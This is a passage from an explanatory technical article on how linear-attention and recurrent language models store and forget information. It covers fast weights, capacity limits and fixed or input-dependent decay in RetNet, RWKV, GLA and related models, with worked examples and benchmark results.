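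The gap between linear and ordinary transformers was larger on language. Schlag and colleagues tested both on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The linear transformer reached 38.3 in a small configuration and 33.0 in a medium one, compared with 34.1 and 29.6 for the ordinary transformer. The linear transformer's speed advantage did not last either. In the talk slides *Linear Transformers for Efficient Sequence Modeling*, Kim lists two problems that later work had to solve: linear attention ran more slowly in practice than optimised versions of softmax attention, and it performed significantly worse.

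### A state that can rest anywhere

Most later models multiply the old state by a transition matrix A_t before they write to it:

S_t = S_(t-1) A_t + v_t k_t^T

A_t is the identity matrix in both the linear attention of 2020 and the additive fast-weight update. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes the same property in continuous time, where the state's rate of change between writes is zero.

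With no input, the state does not change, so every state is a fixed point. A head with 64 features and 64 value entries has 4,096 neutral directions, along which a perturbation neither grows nor decays. Sussillo and Barak's method, which searches for fixed points by minimizing speed, would stop wherever it started because the speed is already zero. The Jacobian is the identity at every state, so the linear analysis is exact. But the fixed points fill the whole space, so there are no other states for them to attract.

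Adding 1 to the first entry of the state after token 2 in the example makes the state (3, 5) instead of (2, 5), and after token 3 it is (6, 5) instead of (5, 5). The unnormalised answer to the query (1, 0) is then 6 instead of 5 from that point on. Nothing in the update separates an error from a stored value, whereas Kleinfeld's two-unit network would have removed the part of the disturbance that lay across its line. The state passes the slowness test for a line attractor because its time constant is infinite. It fails the other two tests of its dynamics because it has no fast directions and disturbances do not die away.

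Linear attention adds each new term to its old state, so its eigenvalues are exactly 1 whatever training does to the weights. It therefore does not need the fine tuning that the eye-position circuit needs. The fixed eigenvalues also help training. In the gradient formulas of Katharopoulos and colleagues, errors at all later tokens contribute to the gradient for an earlier key or value, with no factor that shrinks with distance.

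The drawback is that the state grows as more tokens are processed. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) bounds the state's norm, or overall size, by the sum of the norms of all writes, which increases in proportion to the number of tokens. In its experiment, the state of standard linear attention reached a norm of about 1,600 after 1,000 tokens. Writes in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the state grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

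Real text also has no equivalent of the silence in which the eye circuit holds its position, because every token writes something, relevant or not. Even a token with the value zero, which leaves S unchanged, adds to z in the 2020 model because the features are always positive. The normalised output then shrinks although S has not faded.

### A running average

The effect of the normaliser is easiest to see for a fixed query q. Let n_t = z_t · q be the total weight so far, and let M_t = S_t / n_t be the state after division. Its update is

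M_t = (n_(t-1) / n_t) M_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T / n_t

Each write now shrinks the old state, multiplying it by the ratio of the old normaliser to the new one. Sieber and colleagues derive this ratio as the transition of attention in general.

If every key matches the query equally well, with a product of 1, then n_t = t and the output is a running average:

o_t = ((t − 1)/t) o_(t-1) + v_t / t

Token j enters with a share of 1/j. The following steps multiply this share by j/(j + 1), then (j + 1)/(j + 2), and so on up to (t − 1)/t. The intermediate terms cancel, so the product of these factors is j/t and the token's share after step t is 1/t. All tokens seen so far therefore have equal shares at every step, as an average requires.

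A leaky integrator with a decay of 0.99 behaves quite differently. In the table, each share is a fraction of the total weight, and all inputs have equal weight when they arrive.

| Tokens so far | Factor in the running average | Share of every token in the running average | Share of the first token, decay 0.99 | Share of the newest token, decay 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 10% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
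| 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.58% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.00004% | 1.0% |

The running average's time constant grows with the length of the text, so fading slows down. At token t, the decay factor corresponds to a time constant of about t − 0.5 steps. The first token falls to one thousandth of its initial share by token 1,000, but token 100 does so only at token 100,000. More importantly, the normaliser reduces the shares of all stored tokens by the same factor at each step, so an old token never loses weight relative to a newer one.

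Dilution also weakens the effect of new tokens. After 1,000 equally weighted tokens, the next one can move the average only about a thousandth of the way toward the new value. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) proves a related result for the sizes of the states across a layer's heads. If the writes stay bounded, the relative effect of each new token approaches zero as the accumulated total grows.

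In general the weights are not equal, and an old token's share of the answer falls only with the number of later tokens that match the query. In the three-token example, the second token does not match the query (1, 0), so the total weight stays at 1, the factor is 1 and the answer remains 2. The third token matches and raises the total weight to 2, so the factor is 1/2 and the answer becomes 2/2 + 3/2 = 2.5.

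The factor n_(t-1)/n_t reflects a change in the scale of measurement and is not an eigenvalue of the stored memory. In a real model, the total weight changes as the query changes from token to token. Suppose the third token's query was (1, 0), with a total weight of 2, and a fourth token has the key (1, 0) and the query (0, 1). The normaliser becomes (3, 1), the new total weight is 1, and the factor is 2/1 = 2. Such a factor would normally indicate explosive growth, but here S remains a perfect integrator. Sieber and colleagues show that the factors cancel in the output, where each token's contribution is divided only by the current total weight.

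With positive features, the normaliser can only grow, which Schlag and colleagues identify as a possible source of instability. Irie and Gershman report that later models work without the normaliser.

### The equivalence with fast weights

Schlag and colleagues showed that this layer is a fast-weight programmer. They dropped the softmax altogether and regrouped the sum as before, which gives Schmidhuber's outer-product update with the output S_t q_t. The slow network consists of the trained matrices that compute queries, keys and values from each token. The fast network takes the query as input and has the state matrix S_t as its weights.

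The equivalence concerns the form of the computation. Schmidhuber's 1991 system differed from linear attention in passing its fast weights through an S-shaped function and in giving its fast network the raw input instead of a query computed from it. The normaliser was added in 2020, and Schlag and colleagues exclude it from their claim. Ba and colleagues had already used the regrouping in 2016 to compute their fading matrix as attention to earlier states. Irie and Gershman trace the algebra to a 1964 result by Aizerman and colleagues, which shows that a perceptron can either store its weights or store its training examples and compare each new input with them.

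### More keys than dimensions

Schlag and colleagues saw the state as an associative memory, which led them to a limit on its capacity. A query retrieves one stored value without interference only if its dot product with the key of every other value is zero. If each query is identical to the key it looks for, the keys must be orthogonal. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d such keys, so some values must interfere when more than d are stored.

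If the value 2 is stored under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0.8, 0.6), the state is (2, 0) + (4, 3) = (6, 3). The query (1, 0) then returns 6, which is the correct value 2 plus 0.8 times 5. The query (0.8, 0.6) returns 6.6, which is the correct value 5 plus 0.8 times 2. The normaliser reduces these results to 3.33 and 3.67, which are weighted averages of 2 and 5 and are nearly indistinguishable.

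Two keys in two dimensions do not have to interfere if the query can differ from the key. The query (1, −4/3) has a product of 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so it returns the first key's value exactly, 6 − 4 = 2. A third key in another direction would generally make this impossible. The 2020 feature map produces only positive features, which rules out the query's negative entry. No query can then have a product of exactly zero with any key, so some interference is unavoidable even below the limit.

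The size of the interference can be estimated for random keys of length 1 and unrelated values of similar size. The dot product of two such keys is typically about 1/√d in size. The contributions of n other tokens partly cancel, so their sum is about √(n/d) times the size of one value. With d = 64, the interference is half as large as the stored value after 16 other tokens, equally large after 64 and ten times as large after 6,400. In *Triadic Linear Attention*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) find this gradual loss attractive compared with memories that delete whole entries, such as attention restricted to a window of recent tokens.

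Schlag and colleagues tested the limit with sequences of 20 to 600 distinct key-value pairs, followed by a query for one of them. The keys had 64 entries. With the 2020 feature map, errors began to accumulate at about 60 pairs. They also designed a map that sets many features to exactly zero, so that more keys are at right angles to each other. Versions with 128, 256 and 384 features began to fail as the number of pairs approached the number of features. Softmax attention did best, although training did not fully succeed with more than 500 pairs.

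Sieberling and colleagues addressed the same limit by enlarging the state. They added a second key to each token, so that each write fills a three-dimensional array instead of a matrix. In a small model without decay, each doubling of the second key's length roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could recall. At 16 times the original state size, it stored about 16 times as many pairs with only 8 percent more trained weights outside its word embeddings. The extra capacity therefore came almost entirely from the larger state.

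It is less clear how much this limit matters for ordinary text. Schlag and colleagues doubled the number of features in a small language model from 256 to 512 without improving it, and they suggest that predicting words may not require exact retrieval. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, found that trained models with later update rules often lose little when about half of their key channels are removed. But Sieberling and colleagues raised the average accuracy of a linear-attention language model with decay from 26.4 to 30.7 percent on recall-heavy tasks by quadrupling the size of its state. A transformer of similar size reached 41.6 percent. A trained model with spare channels may still be unable to recall everything it needs, since the keys it has learned may use only part of the available space.

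The additive memory failed much more clearly when it ran without interruption. In most of their language experiments, Schlag and colleagues let each prediction depend on at most 256 or 384 words. They then trained and tested the medium model with additive memory while carrying its state over from one text segment to the next. Its perplexity rose from 33.0 to more than 260, and to more than 1,600 without the normaliser. A model with their delta rule, which removes part of an old value before writing a new one, reached 29.4 under the same conditions. Training instability may have contributed, but interference would be expected to build up in a memory that never discards anything.

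### A linear memory in a nonlinear network

The new state S_t depends linearly on the old one, because the token alone determines the key and value that the layer adds. In an LSTM, by contrast, the gates depend on the network's previous output, so the state affects how it is updated. Nazari and Rusch point out that each row of the state matrix is a separate linear system. All rows share the same transition and keys, but each receives its own entry of the value.

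The recurrence is linear in its state but not in the tokens. Each write multiplies a key by a value, both computed from the same token, so doubling the token's vector quadruples its write when the feature map is the identity. The output then multiplies the state by a query, and the normalised output is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on past tokens.

The model has further nonlinearity outside the recurrence. Katharopoulos and colleagues kept the rest of the transformer, including the feedforward network that processes each token's attention output separately. The next layer computes its keys and values from the feedforward network's output, so its writes depend nonlinearly on what the previous layer has stored.

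Suppose two copies of a model read the same text, but one starts with a disturbed state in its first layer. The difference between the two first-layer states stays constant from token to token. The difference between the second-layer states does change, because the first layer's differing outputs produce different keys and values there. Those differences can add up over the text or partly cancel, depending on the tokens and the trained weights. The eigenvalues of one layer therefore describe that layer's memory exactly for given inputs, but they are not enough to determine whether the whole network recovers from a disturbance.

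When a model generates text instead of reading a fixed text, its output determines the next token, which becomes the input to the first layer. A disturbance anywhere in the network can then change what the first layer writes, and even that layer's simple sum becomes part of a nonlinear feedback system.

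## Fixed decay in RetNet and the early RWKV models, 2023 to 2025

In additive linear attention, the accumulated total dilutes new tokens, and the order of tokens has no effect. Decay addresses both weaknesses. *TransNormerLLM* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's earlier model, which avoided dilution by using local attention in the lower layers but prevented distant tokens from interacting there. *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the weak results of linear attention partly to its poor handling of position.

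Both groups turned to a fixed decay g between 0 and 1, as Ba and colleagues had done for their fast weights in 2016:

S_t = g S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

In the three-token example, a decay of 0.9 changes the state as follows.

| Token | Key | Value | Additive state | State with g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | (2, 5) | (1.8, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | (5, 5) | (4.62, 4.5) |

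The query (1, 0) now returns 4.62, which is 0.81 times 2 plus 3. If the values 2 and 3 were swapped, it would return 4.43, so the state depends on their order. The value 5 has decayed to 4.5 even though no other token used its key, because the decay applies to everything in the state.

### Retention in RetNet

Sun and colleagues call this update retention and built a language model, RetNet, around it. Writing out the steps gives an equivalent form that looks like attention:

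o_t = Σ_i g^(t−i) (q_t · k_i) v_i

with the sum running from i = 1 to t. For the third token and the query (1, 0), the terms are 0.81 × 2, 0.9 × 0 × 5 and 3, which again add up to 4.62. RetNet uses this form for training, in chunks of 512 tokens when the texts are long, and the recurrent form for generating text.

The factor g^(t−i) can also be split into g^t for the query and g^(−i) for the key, which would turn the layer back into additive linear attention. Qin and colleagues warn that the key's factor then grows without limit. With g = 0.96875, the key's factor exceeds the range of 32-bit numbers after about 2,800 tokens. Multiplying the state by g at every step gives the same output without large numbers.

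RetNet also rotates each query and key, pair of entries by pair, through angles proportional to the token's position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. If a pair turns by 30 degrees per token, a key identical to the query before rotation has a match of 0.87 at a distance of one token, 0 at three tokens and −1 at six. Rotation can therefore change the sign of a match as distance grows, whereas fading can only shrink it.

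Sun and colleagues derive both the rotation and the decay from a recurrence with a general transition matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues are complex numbers with magnitude g. Their angles determine how fast each direction rotates, and g determines how fast it fades. Moving the angles into the queries and keys leaves only g in the state update.

### A time constant for each head

A single decay would have to suit both neighbouring words and distant paragraphs. RetNet therefore gives each head its own. By default, head h has the decay

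g = 1 − 2^(−5−h)

with heads numbered from 0, and the values are the same in every layer and never change during training. The first five columns of the table apply this formula to eight heads. Sun and colleagues used a narrower range in their main language models, where 1 − g runs from 1/32 to 1/512 in equal ratios. The last column gives the resulting time constants for their model with 1.3 billion parameters, which has eight heads per layer.

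| Head | Default decay g | Time constant (tokens) | Retention horizon (tokens) | Left of a write after 2,048 tokens | Time constant in the 1.3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96875 | 31.5 | 218 | under 0.001% | 31.5 |
| 1 | 0.98438 | 63.5 | 439 | under 0.001% | 47.1 |
| 2 | 0.99219 | 127.5 | 881 | under 0.001% | 70.2 |
| 3 | 0.99609 | 255.5 | 1,765 | 0.03% | 104.5 |
| 4 | 0.99805 | 511.5 | 3,533 | 1.8% | 155.5 |
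| 5 | 0.99902 | 1,023.5 | 7,070 | 13.5% | 231.4 |
| 6 | 0.99951 | 2,047.5 | 14,144 | 36.8% | 344.1 |
| 7 | 0.99976 | 4,095.5 | 28,291 | 60.6% | 511.5 |

RetNet's default formula ties the longest time constant to the number of heads. With 16 heads, as in the largest RetNet model, that time constant would be about a million tokens. The narrower range of decay rates used in training had the same limits for all model sizes, but it shortened the memory. By the end of a training text of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, even the slowest head retained only 1.8 percent of its first write.

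### Where a head comes to rest

If a head receives no further input, a resting state has to satisfy S = gS. For any g below 1, the only solution is zero. If the same product v k^T arrives at every step, the state levels off as in the one-number leaky integrator, at

S = v k^T / (1 − g)

Under constant input, the slowest head in the default schedule has a resting state 4,096 times the size of a single write. In every head, the distance from the resting state is multiplied by g at each step, in every direction. Each head is therefore a leaky integrator with one resting state for each constant input, and has no line of resting states along which it could hold a value.

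With fixed decay, disturbances die away, unlike in the additive memory, but stored values die away at the same rate. Each RetNet head has 256 entries per key and 512 per value, so its state has 131,072 dimensions, and it decays equally fast along all of them. A single head therefore has no slow direction among fast ones, as a line attractor does.

The heads in a layer form a bank of leaky integrators with different time constants. The slowest head has as many directions as the fastest, and the time constants rise by a steady factor from head to head, 2 in the default schedule and about 1.5 in the trained model. RetNet's schedule has no gap like the tenfold one that follows the Yelp network's slowest mode, so any boundary between its slow and fast directions would be arbitrary.

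Rotation further limits which directions integrate a steady input. When the same token repeats, a pair of entries that doesn't rotate builds up to 1/(1 − g) times a single write, or 1,024 times in head 5. A pair in the same head that rotates by one radian per token has the same time constant of about 1,000 tokens, but it builds up to only 1.04 times a single write because successive writes point in different directions and nearly cancel.

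The normalisation after each head makes the output more persistent than the state. RetNet uses GroupNorm instead of a running normaliser like the one from 2020. GroupNorm rescales each head's output to a standard size, which is needed because heads with different decays produce outputs of very different sizes. Sun and colleagues note that multiplying a head's output by a constant before this step does not change the result. If the writes stopped and the query stayed the same, the state would shrink towards zero while the normalised output, in exact arithmetic, remained constant. In ordinary text the writes continue, and the decay reduces the weight of old tokens relative to new ones.

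### How much decay contributed

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of decay in models with 200 million parameters. The full RetNet, which uses different decay rates across heads, performed best, with a perplexity of 26.05. Giving all heads the same decay of 127/128, a time constant of 127.5 tokens, raised perplexity to 27.02, and removing decay raised it to 27.86.

The differences are modest compared with the gap to the older linear transformer, which had a perplexity of 40.24, so most of RetNet's advantage must come from other parts of its design. Removing its output gate raised perplexity about as much as removing decay. The version without decay still rotated its queries and keys, so the experiment does not test a memory with no information about order.

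Above about 2 billion parameters, RetNet had a lower perplexity than a transformer of the same size. Lengthening the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered RetNet's perplexity from 12.14 to 11.98 and the transformer's from 12.56 to 12.35. Since the transformer also gained little, this test hardly shows what RetNet loses by decaying older inputs. Researchers have since applied RetNet to speech recognition and time series as well as language, according to *A Survey of Retentive Network* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

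### Learned decay in RWKV-4

RWKV is a family of recurrent language models developed by an open-source project. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, describe its fourth version, RWKV-4, and trained it with up to 14 billion parameters. Its decays are also constant while it reads a text, but training sets them, separately for every channel. A channel here is a single position in the layer's vectors, with its own key entry k_t and value entry v_t. It keeps two running totals, a numerator a and a denominator b:

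a_t = e^(−w) a_(t-1) + e^(k_t) v_t

b_t = e^(−w) b_(t-1) + e^(k_t)

The learned number w is never negative, so the decay e^(−w) is at most 1. The channel's output is a weighted average:

(a_(t-1) + e^(u + k_t) v_t) / (b_(t-1) + e^(u + k_t))

The learned bonus u changes the weight of the current token without affecting what the channel stores. The layer then multiplies the result by the receptance, a gate between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current and previous tokens.

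The state in RWKV-4 is a set of vectors rather than a matrix, and the model doesn't match queries to keys. A key only sets how much its token counts. Suppose a channel with a decay of 0.9 reads the values 2, 5 and 3, with every key and the bonus at zero. Before the third token, the decayed sum of values is a = 6.8 and the decayed sum of weights is b = 1.9. The third token adds 3 to a and 1 to b, so the output is 9.8/2.9, or about 3.38. In the matrix memory, the query (1, 0) left out the value 5, but this channel has no query that could do so. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that passing all information through a single vector may limit the recall of small details over long contexts.

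Decay shrinks both totals, a and b, by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't fade. If a run of tokens had such negative keys that e^(k_t) was practically zero, a and b would approach zero while the stored average a/b stayed the same. The official implementation keeps the common scale of a and b as a separate number, which prevents them from becoming too small to divide. Such a channel can hold a graded value through a run of irrelevant tokens if the trained network gives those tokens very negative keys and a negligible bonus-adjusted weight.

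The decay is fixed, but the keys partly control how fast old values lose their share of the stored average, because a token with a large key can change the average quickly. With a decay of 0.99 and all keys at zero, b settles at 100 and each new token contributes 1 percent of the average. A token with e^(k_t) = 100 would contribute about 50 percent.

Peng and colleagues plotted the learned decays of their smallest model (12 layers, 169 million parameters). Many decays in the first layer are close to 0, so those channels respond to little more than the latest tokens. Several in the last layers are equal or very close to 1. Peng and colleagues suggest that the early layers handle local tasks such as parsing and that some late channels preserve information throughout the context. They add that the pattern comes partly from the starting values, which they chose to speed up training.

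A plot of this kind cannot show how long the late channels retain information, because decays of 0.99 and 0.9999 both look close to 1 but have time constants of about 100 and 10,000 tokens. The model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. Over that length, a channel with a decay of 0.99 would lose practically everything, while one with a decay of 0.9999 would lose only about 10 percent.

In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues traced a fact through a model with 430 million parameters. They added noise to the words "The Eiffel Tower" at the input, then restored the original internal state at one layer and token at a time to see where this recovered the answer "Paris". The information first appeared in layer 4, just after "The Eiffel", and moved up through the layers. It then passed from token to token, mostly in layer 20, until the model used it. This fits the idea that later layers carry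 information forward, but the sentence was only a few tokens long, so even a channel that fades quickly could have carried the information.

The order of information in a prompt also affected performance. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 44.2 with prompts written for ChatGPT and 74.8 when the question came before the sentences. A recurrent model cannot return to earlier text, so a question that comes after the sentences cannot affect what the model stored in its state while reading them.

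### From vectors to a matrix in RWKV-5

Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, replaced the vectors with a matrix for each head in RWKV-5, also called Eagle. They dropped the denominator and normalised each head's output instead. In the notation used for RetNet, the update is

S_t = S_(t-1) diag(w) + v_t k_t^T

where diag(w) is a matrix with the decays of the head's 64 key channels on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each decay now multiplies one column of the state. If the two channels in the three-token example had decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the final state would be (4.62, 2.5). The receptance has lost its gating role and acts as the query, and a learned bonus still gives the current token separate treatment.

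Including a few auxiliary vectors, the state grew from 5 numbers per dimension of the model's vectors to 66, or from 20,480 to 270,336 numbers per layer in the 7-billion-parameter model. Eagle scored 3.89 on a Chinese-language benchmark, compared with 3.45 for RWKV-4 at about the same size. The matrix was not the only difference, because Peng and colleagues had also changed the training data and the tokenizer.

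With a separate decay for each channel, a head can have both slow and fast directions, which a RetNet head cannot. If one channel in an Eagle head had a decay close to 1 and the other 63 faded quickly, the 64 entries in its column would be slow and the remaining 4,032 fast. The state would quickly approach a 64-dimensional space and then drift slowly within it. This resembles an approximate plane attractor more than a line attractor, because the channel stores a whole vector of values.

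Eagle can only approximate a perfect integrator, because its decays are always below 1. It computes each decay as w = exp(−exp(ω)) from a trained number ω, which gives a time constant of e^(−ω) tokens. Peng and colleagues started ω at values from −6 to −1, which correspond to time constants from 403 down to 2.7 tokens. They set later layers to decay more slowly at the start, so the middle channel's initial time constant rises from about 19 tokens in the first layer to 116 in the last. Training used texts of 4,096 tokens, so even the slowest channels would have to become much slower to span a whole text. The same paper introduces RWKV-6, called Finch, in which the decay also depends on the input.

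### Training eigenvalues close to 1

Long time constants are hard to train as well as to maintain. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues studied this problem in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), using a simpler network called the Linear Recurrent Unit. Its state is a vector whose entries evolve separately, each with its own learned eigenvalue. Unlike linear attention, it has no keys or queries, and the trained matrices that write to and read from the state are the same at every step.

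Orvieto and colleagues drew the eigenvalues' starting values from a ring just inside the unit circle in the complex plane. They also used the double exponential later found in Eagle to keep the eigenvalues' magnitudes from exceeding 1 during training. This constraint raised accuracy from 65.4 to 93.5 percent on a task of deciding whether two points in an image are connected. On image classification, accuracy began to fall when unconstrained eigenvalues started with magnitudes above 0.9, while constrained ones could start as high as 0.99 and improved accuracy.

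Modes that decay slowly also accumulate large states. With random inputs of size 1, uncorrelated across steps, the average squared size of a mode with eigenvalue a settles at 1/(1 − a²). Orvieto and colleagues therefore multiply each mode's input by a learned factor that starts at √(1 − a²). The table shows the effect for modes that do not rotate.

| Eigenvalue a | Typical state size, random input | Input multiplied by | State under a constant input, before rescaling | After rescaling |
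|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 0.14 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 0.045 | 1,000 | 45 |

After rescaling, random inputs produce a typical state size of 1 for every eigenvalue. A constant input still produces a larger state in a slower mode, so slow modes still respond more strongly to inputs that persist. The drawback is that a single input barely changes the state of a very slow mode.

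The hardest task Orvieto and colleagues tested, Path-X, presents an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. Without rescaling, the network performed at chance even on its training data. Rescaling let it learn the training data, but it still failed on new images. It reached 94.2 percent accuracy only when they also restricted the initial rotation to at most 18 degrees per step. The modes therefore needed slow rotation as well as a long time constant, which is consistent with how little a fast-rotating pair in RetNet can accumulate.

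### Fixed decay in larger models

TransNormerLLM, which Qin and colleagues trained with up to 7 billion parameters, varies its decay by layer as well as by head. For head h of H and layer l of L, counting from 1, the decay is

g = exp(−(8h/H)(1 − l/L))

In a TransNormerLLM with 16 heads and 24 layers, the slowest head has a time constant of about 2 tokens in the first layer, 4 in the middle and 48 in the second-to-last. In the last layer, the exponent is zero, so every head is a perfect integrator. Qin and colleagues wanted lower layers to cover short ranges and the last layer to cover the whole text. They kept the decays fixed because learned ones made the gradients unstable and eventually produced invalid numbers. RWKV and the Linear Recurrent Unit were trained successfully with learned decays, so the instability may have come from how TransNormerLLM represented them.

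Qin and colleagues also introduced Lightning Attention, a way of computing linear attention in blocks that fit into a processor's fast memory. It more than doubled the speed and cut memory use to a quarter. The algorithm applies the decay by multiplying the matches between queries and keys by a mask, which is a table of factors.

The company MiniMax later used lightning attention at a much larger scale. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a hybrid model with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active for each token. Of its 80 layers, 70 use lightning attention and 10 use softmax attention. The simplified equations in *MiniMax-01* show the additive update without a decay factor, so they give no time constants to compare with those of TransNormerLLM or RetNet. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the company's next model, which also uses lightning attention.

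In MiniMax's tests of models with up to 7 billion parameters, lightning attention alone did about as well as softmax attention on most tasks but poorly at finding a specific passage in a long text, so MiniMax kept some softmax layers. With one softmax layer in every eight, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 98.0 on this retrieval test. When MiniMax replaced the lightning layers with softmax attention restricted to a window of recent tokens, the best score at that size was 57.9. The lightning layers must therefore add something to the full softmax layers that a short window cannot.

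The 70 lightning layers of the full model hold about 73 million numbers in their state matrices, however long the text. The 10 softmax layers store 20,480 numbers for each token, so they hold more than the lightning layers after 3,584 tokens, and about 280 times as many at a million tokens.

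## Decay chosen by the input, 2021 to 2024

With a fixed decay, a head forgets an important fact as quickly as a filler word. LSTMs avoid this with a forget gate, a decay that the network recomputes at every step. Peng, Pappas and colleagues, a different group from RWKV's developers, added such a gate to linear attention in *Random Feature Attention* (2021), two years before RetNet appeared.

### One gate for the whole state

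Their model approximates softmax attention with random features, as the Performer does. The optional gate works as follows:

g_t = sigmoid(x_t)

S_t = g_t S_(t-1) + (1 − g_t) v_t k_t^T

Here x_t is a number that trained weights compute from the current token, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns it into a decay between 0 and 1. The normaliser follows the same rule. A token with g_t near 1 leaves the state almost unchanged, while one with g_t near 0 replaces the old contents with its own write. The state is a sum of past writes with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, so it cannot grow larger than the largest write.

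On WikiText-103, the gate lowered the smaller model's perplexity from 35.7 to 32.7 and the larger model's from 27.5 to 25.0. Softmax attention scored 34.5 and 26.2. These models read the text in segments of 512 tokens and started each segment with an empty state. When Peng and colleagues passed the final state on to the next segment instead, perplexity fell further, to 30.5 and 23.5. The additive memory of Schlag and colleagues had failed when its state was carried over in a similar way. The two designs also differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a memory needs some way to discard old contents to run without interruption.

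A single gate multiplies the whole matrix, so all directions shrink by the same factor at each step. The head can decay faster or slower from one step to the next, but it cannot keep one stored value while discarding another.

### A gate for each channel

Gated linear attention (GLA), which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, gives each key channel its own gate:

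S_t = S_(t-1) diag(α_t) + v_t k_t^T

For each channel, trained weights compute a number x from the token, and the decay is

α = sigmoid(x)^(1/16)

The power 1/16 divides the logarithm of the decay by 16, which makes every time constant 16 times as long.

| x | sigmoid(x) | Time constant (tokens) | GLA decay | GLA time constant (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.778 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.958 | 23 |
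| 4 | 0.982 | 55 | 0.9989 | about 880 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | about 3,000 | 0.99998 | about 48,000 |

With a plain sigmoid, an untrained gate, whose x is near 0, would lose almost everything within 10 tokens. With the exponent, its retention horizon is about 160 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose the exponent to encourage slower forgetting, but it also makes sudden forgetting difficult. To cut a channel to one thousandth in a single token, a plain sigmoid gate needs x = −6.9, while a GLA gate needs about −110. GLA can more easily clear a channel gradually, for instance with x = −4 for 28 tokens in a row.

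If the two channels of the three-token example have decays of 1 and 0.5 at every step, the state develops as follows.

| Token | Key | Value | State with decays (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | (2, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | (5, 2.5) |

The first channel integrates perfectly, and the second has lost half of the value 5. A real gate can only approach a decay of 1, so its integration would be slightly imperfect. If the third token instead set the decays to 0 and 1, the final state would be (3, 5). The query (1, 0) would then return 3, the latest value stored under that key, which the additive memory could not recover. But the gate would clear the whole first channel, including anything that tokens with other, overlapping keys had stored there.

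In a single-head layer with token vectors of 1,024 numbers, 512 key channels and 1,024 value entries, computing a separate gate for each entry of the matrix directly from the token would take about 537 million weights. GLA takes about 25,000 because it uses only one gate per key channel and computes all of them from a 16-number summary of the token. Yang and colleagues also tried adding gates for the rows of the matrix, but the improvement was marginal.

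They compared several kinds of decay in models with 340 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens.

| Decay | Training perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.21 |
| Fixed, one per head | 16.55 |
| Input-dependent, one per head | 15.56 |
| Input-dependent, one per channel | 14.77 |

About 80 percent of the total improvement comes from having any decay at all. The rest comes about equally from making the decay depend on the input and from giving each channel its own decay.

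The advantage over fixed decay is less consistent on standard benchmarks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, GLA averaged 51.0 percent on six language tasks and RetNet averaged 48.9. In *HGRN2*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the two models at the same size, on the same tasks and with the same amount of training data, and found averages of 50.4 for GLA and 50.6 for RetNet. The gap was wider on tasks that require a model to extract facts from a document. In the earlier tests, GLA scored 50.6 on one such task and 19.9 on another, compared with 42.8 and 14.3 for RetNet and 66.6 and 27.4 for a transformer.

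### Training in chunks

A recurrence computed one step at a time is slow to train and makes poor use of graphics processors, whose fastest units multiply whole matrices. GLA avoids both problems because its gates depend on the tokens but not on the state, so the layer can compute all the gates for a text before it updates the state. An LSTM cannot do this because its gates depend on its previous output.

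Suppose a chunk has three tokens whose gates for one channel are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, so the channel's earlier contents retain 36 percent of their strength by the end of the chunk. The first token's write retains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of its strength, the second's retains 0.5, and the third's is intact. The layer scales the three keys by 0.4, 0.5 and 1 in this channel, sums their outer products with the values in a single matrix multiplication, and adds 0.36 times the old contents. For outputs within the chunk, the layer multiplies each channel's query-key product by that channel's gates between the two tokens.

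The products can become so small that dividing by them produces numbers too large for the computer to represent. Yang and colleagues avoid this by working with logarithms. The fast matrix units cannot carry out that calculation, so the team splits each chunk into smaller pieces and uses logarithms only within them. At 1.3 billion parameters, GLA trained faster than Mamba, an earlier model with input-dependent decay.

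### Mamba-2, Finch and HGRN2

Mamba-2 comes from state-space models, which describe a memory in continuous time and use a step size to convert it into discrete updates. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) showed that Mamba-2 is also a form of linear attention with one input-dependent decay per head. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives the decay as exp(−rΔ_t), where r is a learned rate and Δ_t = ln(1 + e^(x_t)) is a step size computed from the token. The step size also multiplies the write, so a larger step erases more of the state and writes more strongly.

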